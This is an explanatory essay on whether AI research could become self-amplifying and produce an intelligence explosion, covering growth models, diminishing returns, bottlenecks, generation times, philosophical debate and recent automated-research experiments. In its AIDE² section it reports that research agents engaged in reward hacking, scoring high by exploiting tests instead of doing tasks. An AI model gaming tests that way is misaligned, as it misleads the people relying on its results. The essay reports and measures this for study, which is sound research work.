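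AI changes the model because better software can increase the number of researchers. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and A measures how efficiently they run. If C is the amount of compute available to them, then L = C × A. Doubling efficiency means that twice as many AI researchers can run on the same chips. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

So m = 1 + λ − β, as long as C stays fixed, and m is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β. Economists often write the same condition as r > 1, where r is the ratio λ/β and β is positive.

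Erdil and colleagues explain that when research effort and A both grow exponentially, the ratio r is the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of research effort. If r is 2, A doubles twice for each doubling of research effort. If r is 1, A doubles once. That doubles the AI workforce, which is just enough for the next doubling of A to take the same time. If r is less than 1, the workforce grows too slowly to make up for the problems getting harder, and progress slows.

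We can tell from r alone whether progress speeds up, but not how quickly it does so. Although r and m pass 1 together, m = 1 + β(r − 1), so they are otherwise equal only when β is 1. If λ is 1 and β is 0.2, then r is 5, m is 1.8, and each doubling takes 57 per cent as long as the last. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.1, r is still 5, but m is 1.4 and each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the last.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, averages of existing estimates for three subfields of AI research. Each doubling then takes about 76 per cent as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, the pace of progress rises tenfold within about 17 months. By then A has risen several hundredfold, and the model reaches infinite progress less than two months later. Chan and colleagues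 acknowledge that such models break down as progress approaches infinity, and that economists have tested them only against growth of a few per cent a year.

A λ of 1.40 is also odd, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their output, the opposite of stepping on toes. If we set λ to 1 and keep β at 1.01, r is 0.99 and progress very slowly decelerates. This makes the tenfold speed-up look less secure, but it doesn't refute the example, because refitting the model with λ fixed at 1 might well change β too.

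The assumption that L = C × A is most natural when A measures how efficiently a given AI system runs. Improvements in training, however, give a laboratory more capable systems, not simply more copies. Chan and colleagues treat a gain in training efficiency as a proportional gain in the effective number of researchers, but they call this assumption potentially questionable. A very large number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius, so capability gains could be worth more than the assumption allows.

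### Evidence that ideas get harder to find

The best-known evidence on β comes from fields where people did the research. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that research effort had risen substantially while research productivity had fallen sharply. Its main example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Maintaining that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

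The working-paper version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), explains the method. They define research productivity as the growth rate of some output divided by the effective number of researchers. To estimate that number for the whole US economy, they take spending on research and other intellectual products and divide it by the earnings of highly educated workers. Many growth models treat research productivity as constant, which would mean that a fixed number of researchers could produce steady exponential growth. The data contradict this in nearly every case:

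- In the US economy as a whole, research effort rose 23-fold after the 1930s, while productivity growth slowed somewhat. Research productivity fell by a factor of 41, or by half about every 13 years.
- In agriculture, research productivity for crop yields fell by about 5 per cent a year.
- In cancer research, each published clinical trial went with more than 8 years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one year in 2006. Research productivity had risen in the decade before that, so ideas can also become easier to find for a while.
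- Among companies listed on US stock markets, research productivity fell in more than 85 per cent of the sample.

The figures for chips imply strong returns to research, even though research productivity fell faster for chips than for the US economy, by 6.8 per cent a year compared with about 5 per cent. Bloom and colleagues estimate a β of only 0.2 for chips, compared with 3.4 for the economy. The chip estimate is low because chip density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort doubled a little over four times, so each doubling of effort brought roughly five doublings of density. With λ set to 1, as in these estimates, r is about 5 for chips but only about 0.3 for the economy. Improving a capacity can therefore take ever more research effort even when r is well above 1.

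Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the word "harder". After 25 doublings, chips were about 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, so the next doubling would add about 32 million times as much density as the first. On this view, it is unsurprising that the next doubling takes many more researchers. Bloom and colleagues partly agree, writing that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Exponential growth is a sensible baseline here because strict tracking is also a claim about proportions.

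Solomonoff's speed explosion ignores fishing out, but we can correct it using the estimate for chips. If AI did all the research and β were 0.2, each doubling of speed would take 57 per cent as long as the last, rather than half as long. The series would then end after 4.7 years instead of four, so fishing out would delay the explosion only slightly. But this calculation treats everything that goes into chip research as labour. Chan and colleagues point out that research spending also pays for equipment, so r is lower if only the number of researchers grows.

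Research effort is also hard to measure, because researchers have to decide whose work counts. For a chess program, they could count only the people who develop leading programs or everyone who works on game-playing software, and in a young field the smaller group may grow much faster. Bloom and colleagues had to abandon some possible cases for this reason. For example, they could not construct a suitable research series for the falling price of light, because improvements in generators and several kinds of bulb had all contributed. Erdil and colleagues report the more basic problem that often none of the available measures of research effort explains the data significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect.

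### Inputs that stay fixed

AI research needs experiments as well as researchers, and experiments need compute. If compute is fixed, a larger AI workforce may increase progress by less than L = C × A implies.

Suppose λ is 1 and β is 0.4. If research labour were the only input, m would be 1.6 and progress would accelerate strongly. Now suppose labour and experiments contribute equally, so doubling labour alone raises output by only 41 per cent. If the number of experiments stays fixed, m falls to 1.1. If labour's share is only 30 per cent, m is 0.9, and progress slows down even though AI does all the research.

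Better algorithms could ease this constraint by reducing the compute each experiment needs. But they also increase what a laboratory can achieve in its largest training runs, so experiments may have to be larger to be informative about those runs. Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data that a software-driven intelligence explosion is not possible if the compute needed for experiments grows in proportion to the largest training runs. They don't know whether it does. Small experiments might not reveal what works at a much larger scale, but researchers already make some predictions from very small runs and could get better at it.

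The example with fixed shares may even be too optimistic, because in it enough labour can overcome any shortage of experiments. If nothing can replace the scarce input, extra researchers eventually contribute almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by letting elasticities change over time. In their terms, progress accelerates as long as a 1 per cent rise in A raises dA/dt by more than 1 per cent, with outside inputs fixed. The percentage rise in dA/dt equals m when it is constant, and for an AI laboratory they calculate it from several separate effects.

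Time can be scarce too. Suppose a project takes ten months, and one of those months goes to a step that nobody can speed up. Even if AI did the rest instantly, the project would still take a month, so the laboratory could complete projects at most ten times as often. Chan and colleagues name training runs as the most important time-consuming step, since they can take three months or more. More efficient training would shorten them. Developers can also improve the same model repeatedly through post-training, without retraining it from scratch.

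### Why generation time has to shrink

A minimum length for each project also undermines the growth equation, which assumes that every tiny improvement immediately helps to produce the next one. In a laboratory, an improvement helps only after someone has finished the new model, tool or chip. Ord therefore models AI progress as a series of separate steps, each with its own duration. Aₙ is the level of the capacity after n passes round the loop, and Tₙ is the generation time of the nth pass.

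He then proves a theorem about when A reaches a vertical asymptote. It does so if and only if two conditions hold:

1. The generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total.
2. Aₙ eventually exceeds every finite level.

The proof starts with the case where the generation times have no finite total. Only a finite number of passes can then be complete by any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so A is still finite on that date. If Aₙ never exceeds some level, even infinitely many passes can't take A beyond it. If the total time is finite and Aₙ has no upper limit, infinitely many passes fit in before a certain date, and A exceeds every finite level by then.

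An asymptote requires generation times to approach zero fast enough that their total stays finite. Suppose the first pass takes 12 months, the second 6, the third 4 and the fourth 3, so that the nth pass takes 12/n months. These times approach zero, but their total has no limit. A hundred passes take 62 months and a thousand take 90. No improvement in A, however large, can then produce an asymptote. If instead each pass is 10 per cent shorter than the last, the total never exceeds 120 months, and adding a single unit to A on every pass is enough to produce one.

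With a fixed generation time, A can still grow much faster than exponentially. Suppose each pass takes three months, and successive passes multiply A by 2, 4, 16 and 256. The average doubling time falls from three months to six weeks, then three weeks, then 11 days. If the pattern continues, the doubling time approaches zero, but A remains finite on every date. The continuous equation dA/dt = A², which corresponds to m = 2, would wrongly imply that A becomes infinite on a particular date.

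Ord notes that even continuous equations can give faster-than-exponential growth without an asymptote. One example is dA/dt = A log A, which might apply if each researcher's productivity were proportional to the logarithm of the total number of researchers. Continuous models need a rather special equation to produce this result, but in models with separate steps and a minimum generation time, faster-than-exponential growth never has an asymptote.

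He thinks a minimum is very likely. An AI system can rewrite its own scaffold, the software that connects it to tools and organises its work, in seconds. Designing better pre-training takes months, and developing the next method of printing the most advanced chips takes decades. The fast loops change only a small part of the system, so he expects their gains to run out quickly unless the slower loops also advance. This is a judgement, not a measurement, but it fits the stages of AI development, in which a new scaffold cannot replace a better model.

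He uses this to derive the phases he finds plausible for an intelligence explosion. At first, people do the research and A grows exponentially. As AI takes over more of the work, generation times fall and growth becomes faster than exponential. When generation times approach their minimum, growth settles into a new, much faster exponential. Finally, A approaches its ceiling and levels off.

Suppose, for example, that each pass raises A by 10 per cent. The first pass takes a year, and each later pass takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, down to a minimum of one month. A rises about tenfold in the first nine years. After that it roughly triples every year, compared with 10 per cent growth in the first year. Ord warns that even a simple speed-up could be dangerous. If AI made research ten times as fast and changed nothing else, laboratories would make a decade of progress every year.

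### How the tests can disagree

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish feedback loops, self-sustaining acceleration and full automation of AI research, which people often conflate. A feedback loop exists whenever a system's output later becomes its input, as when engineers use computers to design better computers. Most technologies probably have such loops. Self-sustaining acceleration is much rarer, because progress has to speed up without any growth in outside inputs. Fully automating AI research does not guarantee it. If λ is 0.6 and β is 1, for example, m is 0.6 and a fully automated laboratory makes slower and slower progress on a fixed supply of compute.

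They reserve "intelligence explosion" for cases where capabilities reach infinity in finite time. A minimum generation time makes an explosion impossible by that definition. Chan and colleagues use the term more loosely, for an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. They regard self-sustaining acceleration as necessary for a software-driven explosion, but that acceleration could end long before A approached infinity. The looser definition is closer to Good's idea and more useful for judging what might happen.

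A capacity can pass Chalmers's test and fail the tests that include time, or the reverse:

| Case | Strict tracking | Growth over time |
|---|---|---|
| G rises 10 per cent a generation, and each generation takes a year | holds | steady exponential, with a hundredfold rise in 49 years |
| G doubles each generation, but each generation takes twice as long as the last | holds | a straight line |
| G follows the growth equation with m = 0.8, and a generation takes a year | fails | slows down, but G still rises a thousandfold in 20 years |
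| G starts at 1 and gains 1 each generation, and each generation takes half as long as the last | fails | reaches an asymptote |

In the first case, the capacity is self-amplifying in Chalmers's sense, provided people can start the process. But its growth rate never rises, so it lacks the accelerating growth that *Against the singularity hypothesis* treats as part of the singularity hypothesis. In the second case, the capacity grows only linearly, which is even further from an explosion, although every system can build one twice as good as itself.

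In the third case, the capacity fails both kinds of test but still grows a great deal. Under the growth equation, growth with m below 1 never stops, although Cunningham and colleagues describe it as fizzling out. A ceiling on G would have to come from something the equation leaves out. The initial pace matters a lot, since the thousandfold rise would take two centuries if the first doubling took ten years instead of one.

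The difference also affects how we should interpret early signs of acceleration. Suppose a measure of AI capability grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. Ord points out that if the growth rate kept rising by the same amount each month, the measure would still be finite on every date, though someone using the simple growth equation might infer that m is above 1 and an asymptote is coming. We can't tell from measurements over a limited period whether an asymptote is coming, because growth may speed up or slow down later. An m above 1 is still some evidence for an explosion, but we also need to know how m is changing and how far generation times can fall. Ord suggests requiring the leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for pre-training and for post-training on tasks whose answers can be checked automatically.

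## Testing general intelligence

Good's original candidate was general intelligence, and most of the philosophical debate about self-amplification concerns it. The main difficulty is defining it. If we assume for now that every system has a definite amount of intelligence, we can ask whether more intelligence brings proportionately more ability to build intelligent systems.

### The Turing example

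Chalmers gives this claim only a few sentences of direct support. He expects a 10 per cent increase in intelligence-related capacities to produce breakthroughs that make the next increase much larger than 10 per cent. His evidence is the supposedly small difference in design ability between Turing and an average person. This example is not direct evidence about creation capacity, and it has other weaknesses.

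In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad objects that the Turing example is a single observation from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He accepts that returns can be proportionate or better at that stage, but doubts that they stay so through many rounds of improvement. He also thinks the example confuses intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. It is also unclear why the difference between Turing and an average person should count as small. If we judge design ability by what people manage to design, the difference was huge, and the returns may have been no more than proportionate.

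The comparison also credits one person with the work of many. Turing relied on decades of mathematical logic, and the German engineer Konrad Zuse had a programmable computer running by 1941 without Turing's help. If Turing had never lived, people would probably have built computers anyway, perhaps a few years later. If he had lived in the Stone Age, he would not have designed one. A designer's achievements depend on accumulated knowledge as well as intelligence, and the example doesn't separate the two.

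Chalmers argues more generally that it would be surprising if evolution had recently reached the top of the space of possible minds. A process that improves a design in small steps might get stuck at a local peak, where every small change makes the design worse. But the space has an enormous number of dimensions, so there are many possible routes upward. Designers can also leap to a promising design some distance away. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) gives the example of the freely rotating wheel, which is easy for engineers but has evolved only a handful of times, because the intermediate forms are hard to reach.

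This argument makes it likely that minds better than ours are possible and that designers can build some of them, but it doesn't establish how large each improvement will be. There could be many ways to improve a mind even if each improvement is smaller than the last.

### Reasons to doubt sustained growth

Thorstad grants that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level, but he gives five reasons to doubt that intelligence will grow as much as the singularity hypothesis requires. At 2 per cent growth a year, a thousandfold rise in intelligence would take almost 350 years. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty.

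He first argues that the claim of a long period of accelerating growth is extraordinary, meaning that it has a low prior probability, so it needs very strong evidence. Growth that looks explosive often slows down. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model from 1960 implied that it would become infinite by 2026, but it is now a little over 8 billion.

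The history of economic growth makes the claim seem less extraordinary than the population example suggests. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) cites estimates by the economist Robin Hanson that the world economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it, and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. Another jump as large as the last would reduce the doubling time to three months. In an online forum discussion of *Summary* (Harris, 2024), which condensed Thorstad's paper, Thorstad replied to a similar point that moving from one steady growth rate to a faster one is different from accelerating continuously. That is a fair defence of his definition, but a jump of this kind in machine intelligence would still be close to what Good had in mind.

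His next reason is that good ideas become harder to find, as Bloom and colleagues found for chips. He adds that a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research led to more than forty approved drugs in the US in the 1950s but fewer than one in the 2000s. He thinks AI researchers would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems rather than the people working on them.

In the discussion of Harris's summary, Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI replied that growth can be explosive even with strongly diminishing returns, as in Jones's model when r is above 1. Thorstad answered that he had never called diminishing returns a decisive obstacle, only one of several reasons for doubt. In a blog post, though, he had written that if each doubling is harder than the last, progress must slow down even if AI does all the research. A commenter on *Summary*, an earlier forum post about the paper,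 pointed out that this doesn't follow, and that the paper doesn't contain the mistake.

Sevilla's reply shows that diminishing returns don't rule out an intelligence explosion, but not that one will happen. It assumes that more capable systems do enough additional research to outpace the rising difficulty, and this assumption is close to the proportionality thesis. Ord proved that a vertical asymptote would also require generation times to approach zero.

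The third reason is that bottlenecks, the steps that nobody can speed up, limit an algorithm just as they limit a research project. Some commenters on Harris's summary replied that the inputs to AI can partly replace each other. For example, a developer short of data can look for algorithms that need less of it, or use compute to generate more. Commenters also replied that the same argument would wrongly imply that programs could not become superhuman at chess and Go. Those programs show that people can overcome bottlenecks in particular fields, but not that a self-improving system could quickly overcome its own.

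Physical limits are the fourth reason. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips overheat if they use too much power, and new factories cost billions of dollars. These are good reasons to expect hardware progress to slow. They matter less for software, and they don't put the limit near human intelligence, since the human brain runs on about 20 watts. Thorstad accepts that people may find ways around particular limits, but expects growth to slow while they search.

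### Linear gains from exponential hardware

Thorstad's fifth reason is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the hardware behind it. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that the computing power used in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and underground oil reservoir modelling grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. He adds that the number of transistors in the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. If intelligence lags behind hardware like this, even exponential growth in intelligence would require hardware to grow faster than exponentially.

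Whether growth is "linear" depends on the scale, and the chess and Go results are in Elo points, which are logarithmic. Thorstad invites his opponents to name a plausible measure of performance that has grown exponentially, and says that nobody has. The odds of winning are one such measure, and METR's time horizon, which has grown exponentially since 2019, is another. But changing the scale doesn't answer his other question, which is why growth on any such measure should bring proportionate growth in the ability to design intelligent systems.

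Yudkowsky uses the hardware evidence to construct an argument that self-improvement would stall, though he doesn't accept it. Suppose an AI puts w units of work into improving itself and gains only log(w) in performance. If it adds that gain to its work and tries again, it gets log(w + log(w)), and so on. With base-10 logarithms and 100 units of work, the successive results are 2, 2.0086 and 2.0086, so they stop growing almost at once.

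This argument adds performance to work as if they had the same units, so that two points of performance are worth two units of work. But a point of performance might multiply the work a system can do. Suppose intelligence is the base-10 logarithm of effective compute, meaning compute adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms, so that each tenfold rise adds one point. Suppose also that effective compute grows in proportion to how productive the AI systems are at research. The outcome depends on how much more productive one extra point makes them:

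| Effect of one extra point on research productivity | Exponent m in the growth equation | Growth of effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| doubles it | 0.3 | slower than exponential |
| multiplies it by 10 | 1 | exponential |
| multiplies it by 30 | about 1.5 | faster than exponential |

Exponential growth in hardware produces linear gains in intelligence in all three cases. The survey measured how compute affects performance, but self-amplification also depends on how performance affects research, which can't be determined from any of the survey's five fields. Thorstad has shown that hardware growth alone doesn't establish an intelligence explosion, but not that the loop as a whole has weak returns.

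The same gap affects his point about scaling laws, which describe how a model's prediction errors fall as developers increase its size, training data and compute. The errors fall too slowly for the proportionality that Chalmers needs. But we would also need to know how much a given fall in errors improves a model's ability to design its successor.

### What it would mean for intelligence to explode

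Contributors to the 2012 *Journal of Consciousness Studies* symposium on Chalmers's paper said little about proportionality, but several questioned either the idea of measuring intelligence or the process that was supposed to increase it.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that any measure of intelligence people devise will be so centred on humans that it distorts what it is supposed to measure. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something we care about, so an explosion on it would still matter. This defends the importance of the conclusion well, but proportionality also requires a scale on which ratios are meaningful, and we can care about a quantity that has no such scale.

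Hanson thought the conclusion was too weak to be interesting, since IQ scores were already rising by three points a decade, and this trend and cultural development would eventually lead to superintelligence on their own. Chalmers answered that three points a decade is only 90 points in three centuries, far short of the gap between a mouse and a human.

McDermott doubted that any method of improving AI could be extended without limit. Chalmers agreed, but expected more intelligent systems to keep finding new methods. He added that even if algorithms could improve only slightly, greater speed and numbers might produce a system that did in one second what the hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years. But this reply substitutes speed and numbers for intelligence, and they are separate candidates for the self-amplifying capacity.

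Hutter, a computer scientist broadly sympathetic to Chalmers, looked more closely at how speed differs from intelligence. If a simulated world and everyone in it ran a thousand times faster, the inhabitants would notice no change unless they could see outside. People outside would see activity too fast to follow, but nobody in the simulation would have become more intelligent. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarises a related objection from Walsh, that a dog will never beat a decent human player at chess, however fast it thinks.

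Chalmers replied that the inhabitants would probably notice something, because some processes in their world would not speed up. He agreed that it's hard to draw a sharp line between speed and intelligence. He proposed separating gains in speed from improvements in algorithms as well as we can, then stipulating which count as intelligence. This is workable, but whether intelligence explodes could then depend on the stipulation.

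Hutter uses a formal definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which he regards as the most comprehensive definition available. It gives every system a score between 0 and 1, based on its expected performance averaged over all environments, with more weight on simpler ones. The highest score belongs to an ideal agent called AIXI, which no computer could run, although real systems could get closer and closer to it.

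A maximum score limits how far self-amplification can go. If people scored 0.5, no system could be more than twice as intelligent as they are, whereas a score of 0.001 would leave room for an almost thousandfold rise. Hutter doubts that people are near the maximum but can't rule it out, so we don't know how much room G has to grow on this measure.

We could remove the ceiling by replacing the score I with 1/(1 − I), which grows without limit as I approaches 1. Hutter considers this for a chess program and rejects it, because a program with a score 0.001 higher is still just a tiny bit better. But he also thinks that among systems close to the maximum, a tiny advantage might decide who survives or holds power, much as a split second decides a race. So even with a precise definition, we still have to choose a scale that suits the question. He also finds an intelligence explosion implausible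 with fixed computing resources, even if algorithms improve, which would rule out one driven purely by software. This is his judgement, and he doesn't estimate how far algorithms could improve.

### The evidence from human evolution

Yudkowsky tries to estimate the returns from a real case in which intelligence rose a great deal. He asks how much a system gains when it uses its thinking ability to improve that same ability, and compares the answer to k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces in a nuclear reactor. In the first reactor, k was 1.0006, just enough for the reaction to sustain itself. The neutron level doubled every two minutes because a few of the neutrons were delayed. Without the delay, it would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k. The comparison is only an illustration, but it shows how much generation time affects the speed of growth even when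 the return stays the same.

His main evidence comes from hominids, here meaning humans and their extinct relatives. He counts 3.2 million years from *Australopithecus*, an early relative with a small brain, to *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million from there to modern humans. If brains had become much harder to improve as they got better, the second step should have taken far longer than the first. Brain size also seems to have grown at a steady or slightly increasing pace.

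Yudkowsky also uses brain size to argue against the hardware objection. Human brains are only about four times as large as those of chimpanzees, so the rise to human intelligence did not require a hundredfold increase in hardware. The brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. If a mutation let it do the same work with 19 per cent, and extra thinking were of little use, we would expect brains to shrink and save the energy. Because they grew instead, he infers that better mental algorithms made additional brain tissue more valuable.

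Selection for intelligence might have grown stronger over time and so hidden falling returns. Yudkowsky thinks it probably did grow stronger, but he uses population genetics to limit how much this could explain. A mutation that raises fitness by 3 per cent has about a 6 per cent chance of spreading through a whole population, and takes about 875 generations to do so among half a million individuals. With an advantage of 0.3 per cent, the chance falls to 0.6 per cent and the time rises to 8,750 generations. If the benefit of each improvement had collapsed, evolution would have nearly stopped. But this limit applies to reproductive success, so small gains in intelligence could still have brought large gains in reproduction, for instance if people strongly preferred slightly cleverer partners. Yudkowsky acknowledges this possibility but considers it a strained explanation for the whole record.

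The argument is reasonable evidence that intelligence did not become drastically harder to improve on the way to the human level, but weaker evidence about what happens above that level. Our ancestors may also have been unusually lucky, since only a lineage that succeeded would contain anyone to study its history. Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman made this point about evolution in general in the symposium.

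More importantly, no hominid designed its own successor. Natural selection produced each improvement, and it did not get better at designing brains as brains improved. The record is therefore some evidence of how quickly the problem gets harder (β in Jones's model), but not of whether more intelligent designers are proportionately better at designing minds. Yudkowsky expects AI to improve faster than people did because it can use its intelligence to improve its own hardware and algorithms, which people have never been able to do with their brains. That is a plausible reason to expect feedback, but we can't infer the strength of that feedback from hominid evolution, which had none.

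Much of what separates people from chimpanzees may also come from language. People built nuclear weapons and landed on the Moon using knowledge that many people had accumulated and passed on. If accumulating knowledge was a threshold that our ancestors could cross only once, a further rise in intelligence might bring a much smaller benefit. Yudkowsky replies that people may be only slightly past the threshold, since AI systems could copy themselves and share skills directly. He adds that printing brought large gains long after speech and writing. Both points are reasons to expect large gains from better communication and larger numbers, whether or not individual intelligence amplifies itself.

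### Why general intelligence neither passes nor fails

*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a recent response to the philosophical critics, argues that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that recursive self-improvement plausibly could change the abilities of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind current AI systems, quickly and in ways that matter for safety. This more modest claim seems right given the arguments above. It is about what models can do, so it doesn't require a total amount of intelligence that grows by orders of magnitude.

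General intelligence is not defined well enough for us to tell whether it passes the test. On Hutter's measure, it must eventually stop amplifying itself, but we don't know how far people are from the maximum or how the score relates to design ability. On a benchmark scale, the verdict can depend on where zero is set. If we define intelligence as whatever makes a system good at building AI, we are testing AI design skill rather than general intelligence.

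Thorstad recognises that this doesn't refute the intelligence explosion argument, since Chalmers's version may not need the concept of general intelligence. But Thorstad's doubts based on harder problems, bottlenecks and physical limits don't depend on that concept either, so they also apply to the narrower capacities that might replace it.

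## Testing programming and AI design skill

Programming ability is easier to test than general intelligence because people can usually agree on whether a program works and how fast it runs. It was Chalmers's main example, and he thought that people probably met the takeoff condition for it. For individual programmers, this now looks right on many tasks. Cunningham and colleagues report that the leading models of 2026 generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but the models had low pass rates on complex debugging.

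Strict tracking is harder to establish because a modern system gets its skill from training, not from direct programming, which Chalmers rightly doubted would lead to AI. If engineers did program AI directly, a better programmer would write a better successor. With training, even flawless code can produce a mediocre programmer if the data are poor or the method is weak. We therefore have to ask what one system's programming skill contributes to the training of the next.

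### Three parts of the skill

Building AI involves writing research code, optimising known algorithms, and designing new architectures or training methods. These contribute to a successor in different ways.

Writing research code means turning an idea into software that tests it correctly. If two laboratories train the same network on the same data by the same method, and both programs are correct, the two models will be about equally good even if one laboratory has much better programmers. The better programmers will finish sooner and ruin fewer experiments, so their laboratory can test more ideas each month. This shortens the generation time, but it raises creation capacity only if the laboratory has good ideas and enough compute to test them. So a system may write excellent code without making its successor a better coder. METR (2026) notes that AI has significantly increased the amount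 of code people produce, but that it's difficult to say how this affects research productivity.

Optimising a known algorithm means getting the same result with less compute, for instance by adjusting settings or rewriting slow routines. This helps the successor more directly, because the laboratory can spend the saved compute on a bigger training run. On the figures Cunningham and colleagues use, a 12 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about three-quarters of a point to a model's score on Epoch AI's capabilities index. That would be a useful gain, since one point separates Claude Opus 4.8 from Claude Opus 4.7. The skill would amplify itself only if the successor could then find further optimisations at least as valuable.

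New architectures and training methods can bring much larger gains. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, give examples from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. In October 2024, human contributors introduced Muon, a new rule for adjusting the weights during training, which cut the training time by 21 per cent, from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. Developers have since used Muon in models thousands of times larger, such as the trillion-parameter Kimi K2. One AI contribution replaced slow loops with faster library calls, for a gain of about 1.2 per cent, and another merged two operations on the chip, for about 0.9 per cent. The case for calling a system self-amplifying would be much stronger if it could regularly invent methods like Muon than if it could only make existing code run faster.

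### Karpathy's autoresearch

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, which has an AI agent try to improve the training of a small language model. (An agent is an AI system that carries out long tasks on its own, using software tools.) The agent edits the training code, trains the model for about five minutes on a single chip, and keeps the change if the model's prediction errors fall. Karpathy ran it for about two days on nanochat, a project whose code he had already tuned by hand. It tried roughly 700 changes and kept about 20.

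According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), the agent found these changes on a 12-layer model, but they also worked on a 24-layer one, even though tricks that work on small models often fail on larger ones. Together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, by about 11 per cent, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. The changes were modest. Cunningham and Shetty mention adjusted constants, an extra scaling factor, and even a different random seed, which is closer to luck than to design. Karpathy called the improvements real but said they weren't yet groundbreaking research.

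A second round seems to have gained slightly less. RepoPilot, a site that describes software projects, lists two successive autoresearch entries on nanochat's leaderboard. The latest time, from 14 March, is 1.65 hours, a further cut of about 8 per cent.

The second round started from the improved training code, but the agent doing the research was no better. A model that matches GPT-2 can't do this kind of research, so a much more capable model ran the search, and nanochat's faster training did not improve that model. Even if later rounds had produced equally large gains, they would not have shown that optimisation skill amplifies itself. To show that, Karpathy would have had to use the better training methods to build a new agent and have it continue the search.

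### AIDE² and the improvement of a research agent

Weco AI came closer to closing the loop with AIDE², a system described in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026). In the system's inner loop, a research agent works on problems such as machine learning tasks. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code to make it more efficient at research. The rewriting changes only the scaffold, which includes the agent's instructions and its method of searching for solutions, and leaves the weights of the underlying language models unchanged.

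Weco compared the results with a research agent that its engineers had developed over two years. The best agent from the automated process matched or beat it on four benchmarks that the process had not used. On another set of tasks, Weco measured reward hacking, or getting a high score by exploiting the test instead of doing the task. The rate fell from 55 to 32 per cent, compared with 39 per cent for the engineers' agent.

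According to Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), a summary of Weco's earlier report on the project, the outer loop took 100 steps in eight days, rejected about 90 per cent of the proposed changes, and produced seven successively better versions. One of them used a search method that Weco's engineers had never tried. It also shortened its own prompts sixteenfold and used the freed budget for more search, which helped because every version had the same budget.

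Each accepted version had to beat the previous best, so the process preserved its gains. It's unclear whether the later gains were as large. On one benchmark of machine learning tasks, the two strongest versions, 47 and 85, gained 0.053 and 0.042 respectively. The difference may be noise, but it isn't evidence that improvement was speeding up.

In the experiment most relevant to self-amplification, Weco put the improved agent, version 47, in the outer loop to do the improving. Progress levelled off after about 20 steps instead of 40, but the final result was not significantly better. In Chalmers's terms, version 47 had more research skill (G), but its creation capacity (G′) had not measurably improved. If this pattern continued, each generation would reach the same ceiling sooner.

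The experiment doesn't prove that creation capacity stayed the same. Running one noisy search inside another makes small gains hard to detect, and the fixed language model in the inner loop may have limited every version. Weco calls the point at which the improved agent becomes a better improver "Ignition", and acknowledged that AIDE² had not reached it. In *Bilevel Autoresearch* (2026), an outer loop similarly studies how an inner loop searches and writes new search methods for it. The paper also reports better optimisation by the inner loop, but this doesn't show that the outer loop became better at making improvements.

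*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) uses an existing distinction between weak and strong self-improvement. Weak self-improvement produces better results within a fixed framework and has diminishing returns, while strong self-improvement makes a system better at improving itself. The paper concludes that no deployed system has convincingly achieved the strong form. Version 47's faster progress might count as a small step towards it, since the improved agent did become faster at making improvements.

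### METR's comparison with human effort

METR asked how much AI agents could improve software that people had already optimised heavily. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, in which the chips and the target error are fixed but contestants can change almost everything else about the training. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the training time from about 45 minutes to less than two, across 82 records.

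METR measures the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value only below that budget. To estimate what human progress costs, METR interviewed two leading contributors, who recalled spending about 140 hours on six records that together saved 9.8 per cent of the training time. From the interviews and other evidence, METR estimated that each 1 per cent improvement takes about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

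METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each, including the cost of experiments, to improve on record 78, which took 85.56 seconds. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, as their apparent gains disappeared when METR remeasured them. The best two, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, gained about 1.5 and 1 per cent, which gave them expenditure horizons of $3,300 and $2,300. Those figures depend heavily on the cost of human work. The horizons would fall to $120 and $160 if people could achieve a 1 per cent improvement for $1,000, and rise to $14,400 and $9,400 if it cost them $10,000.

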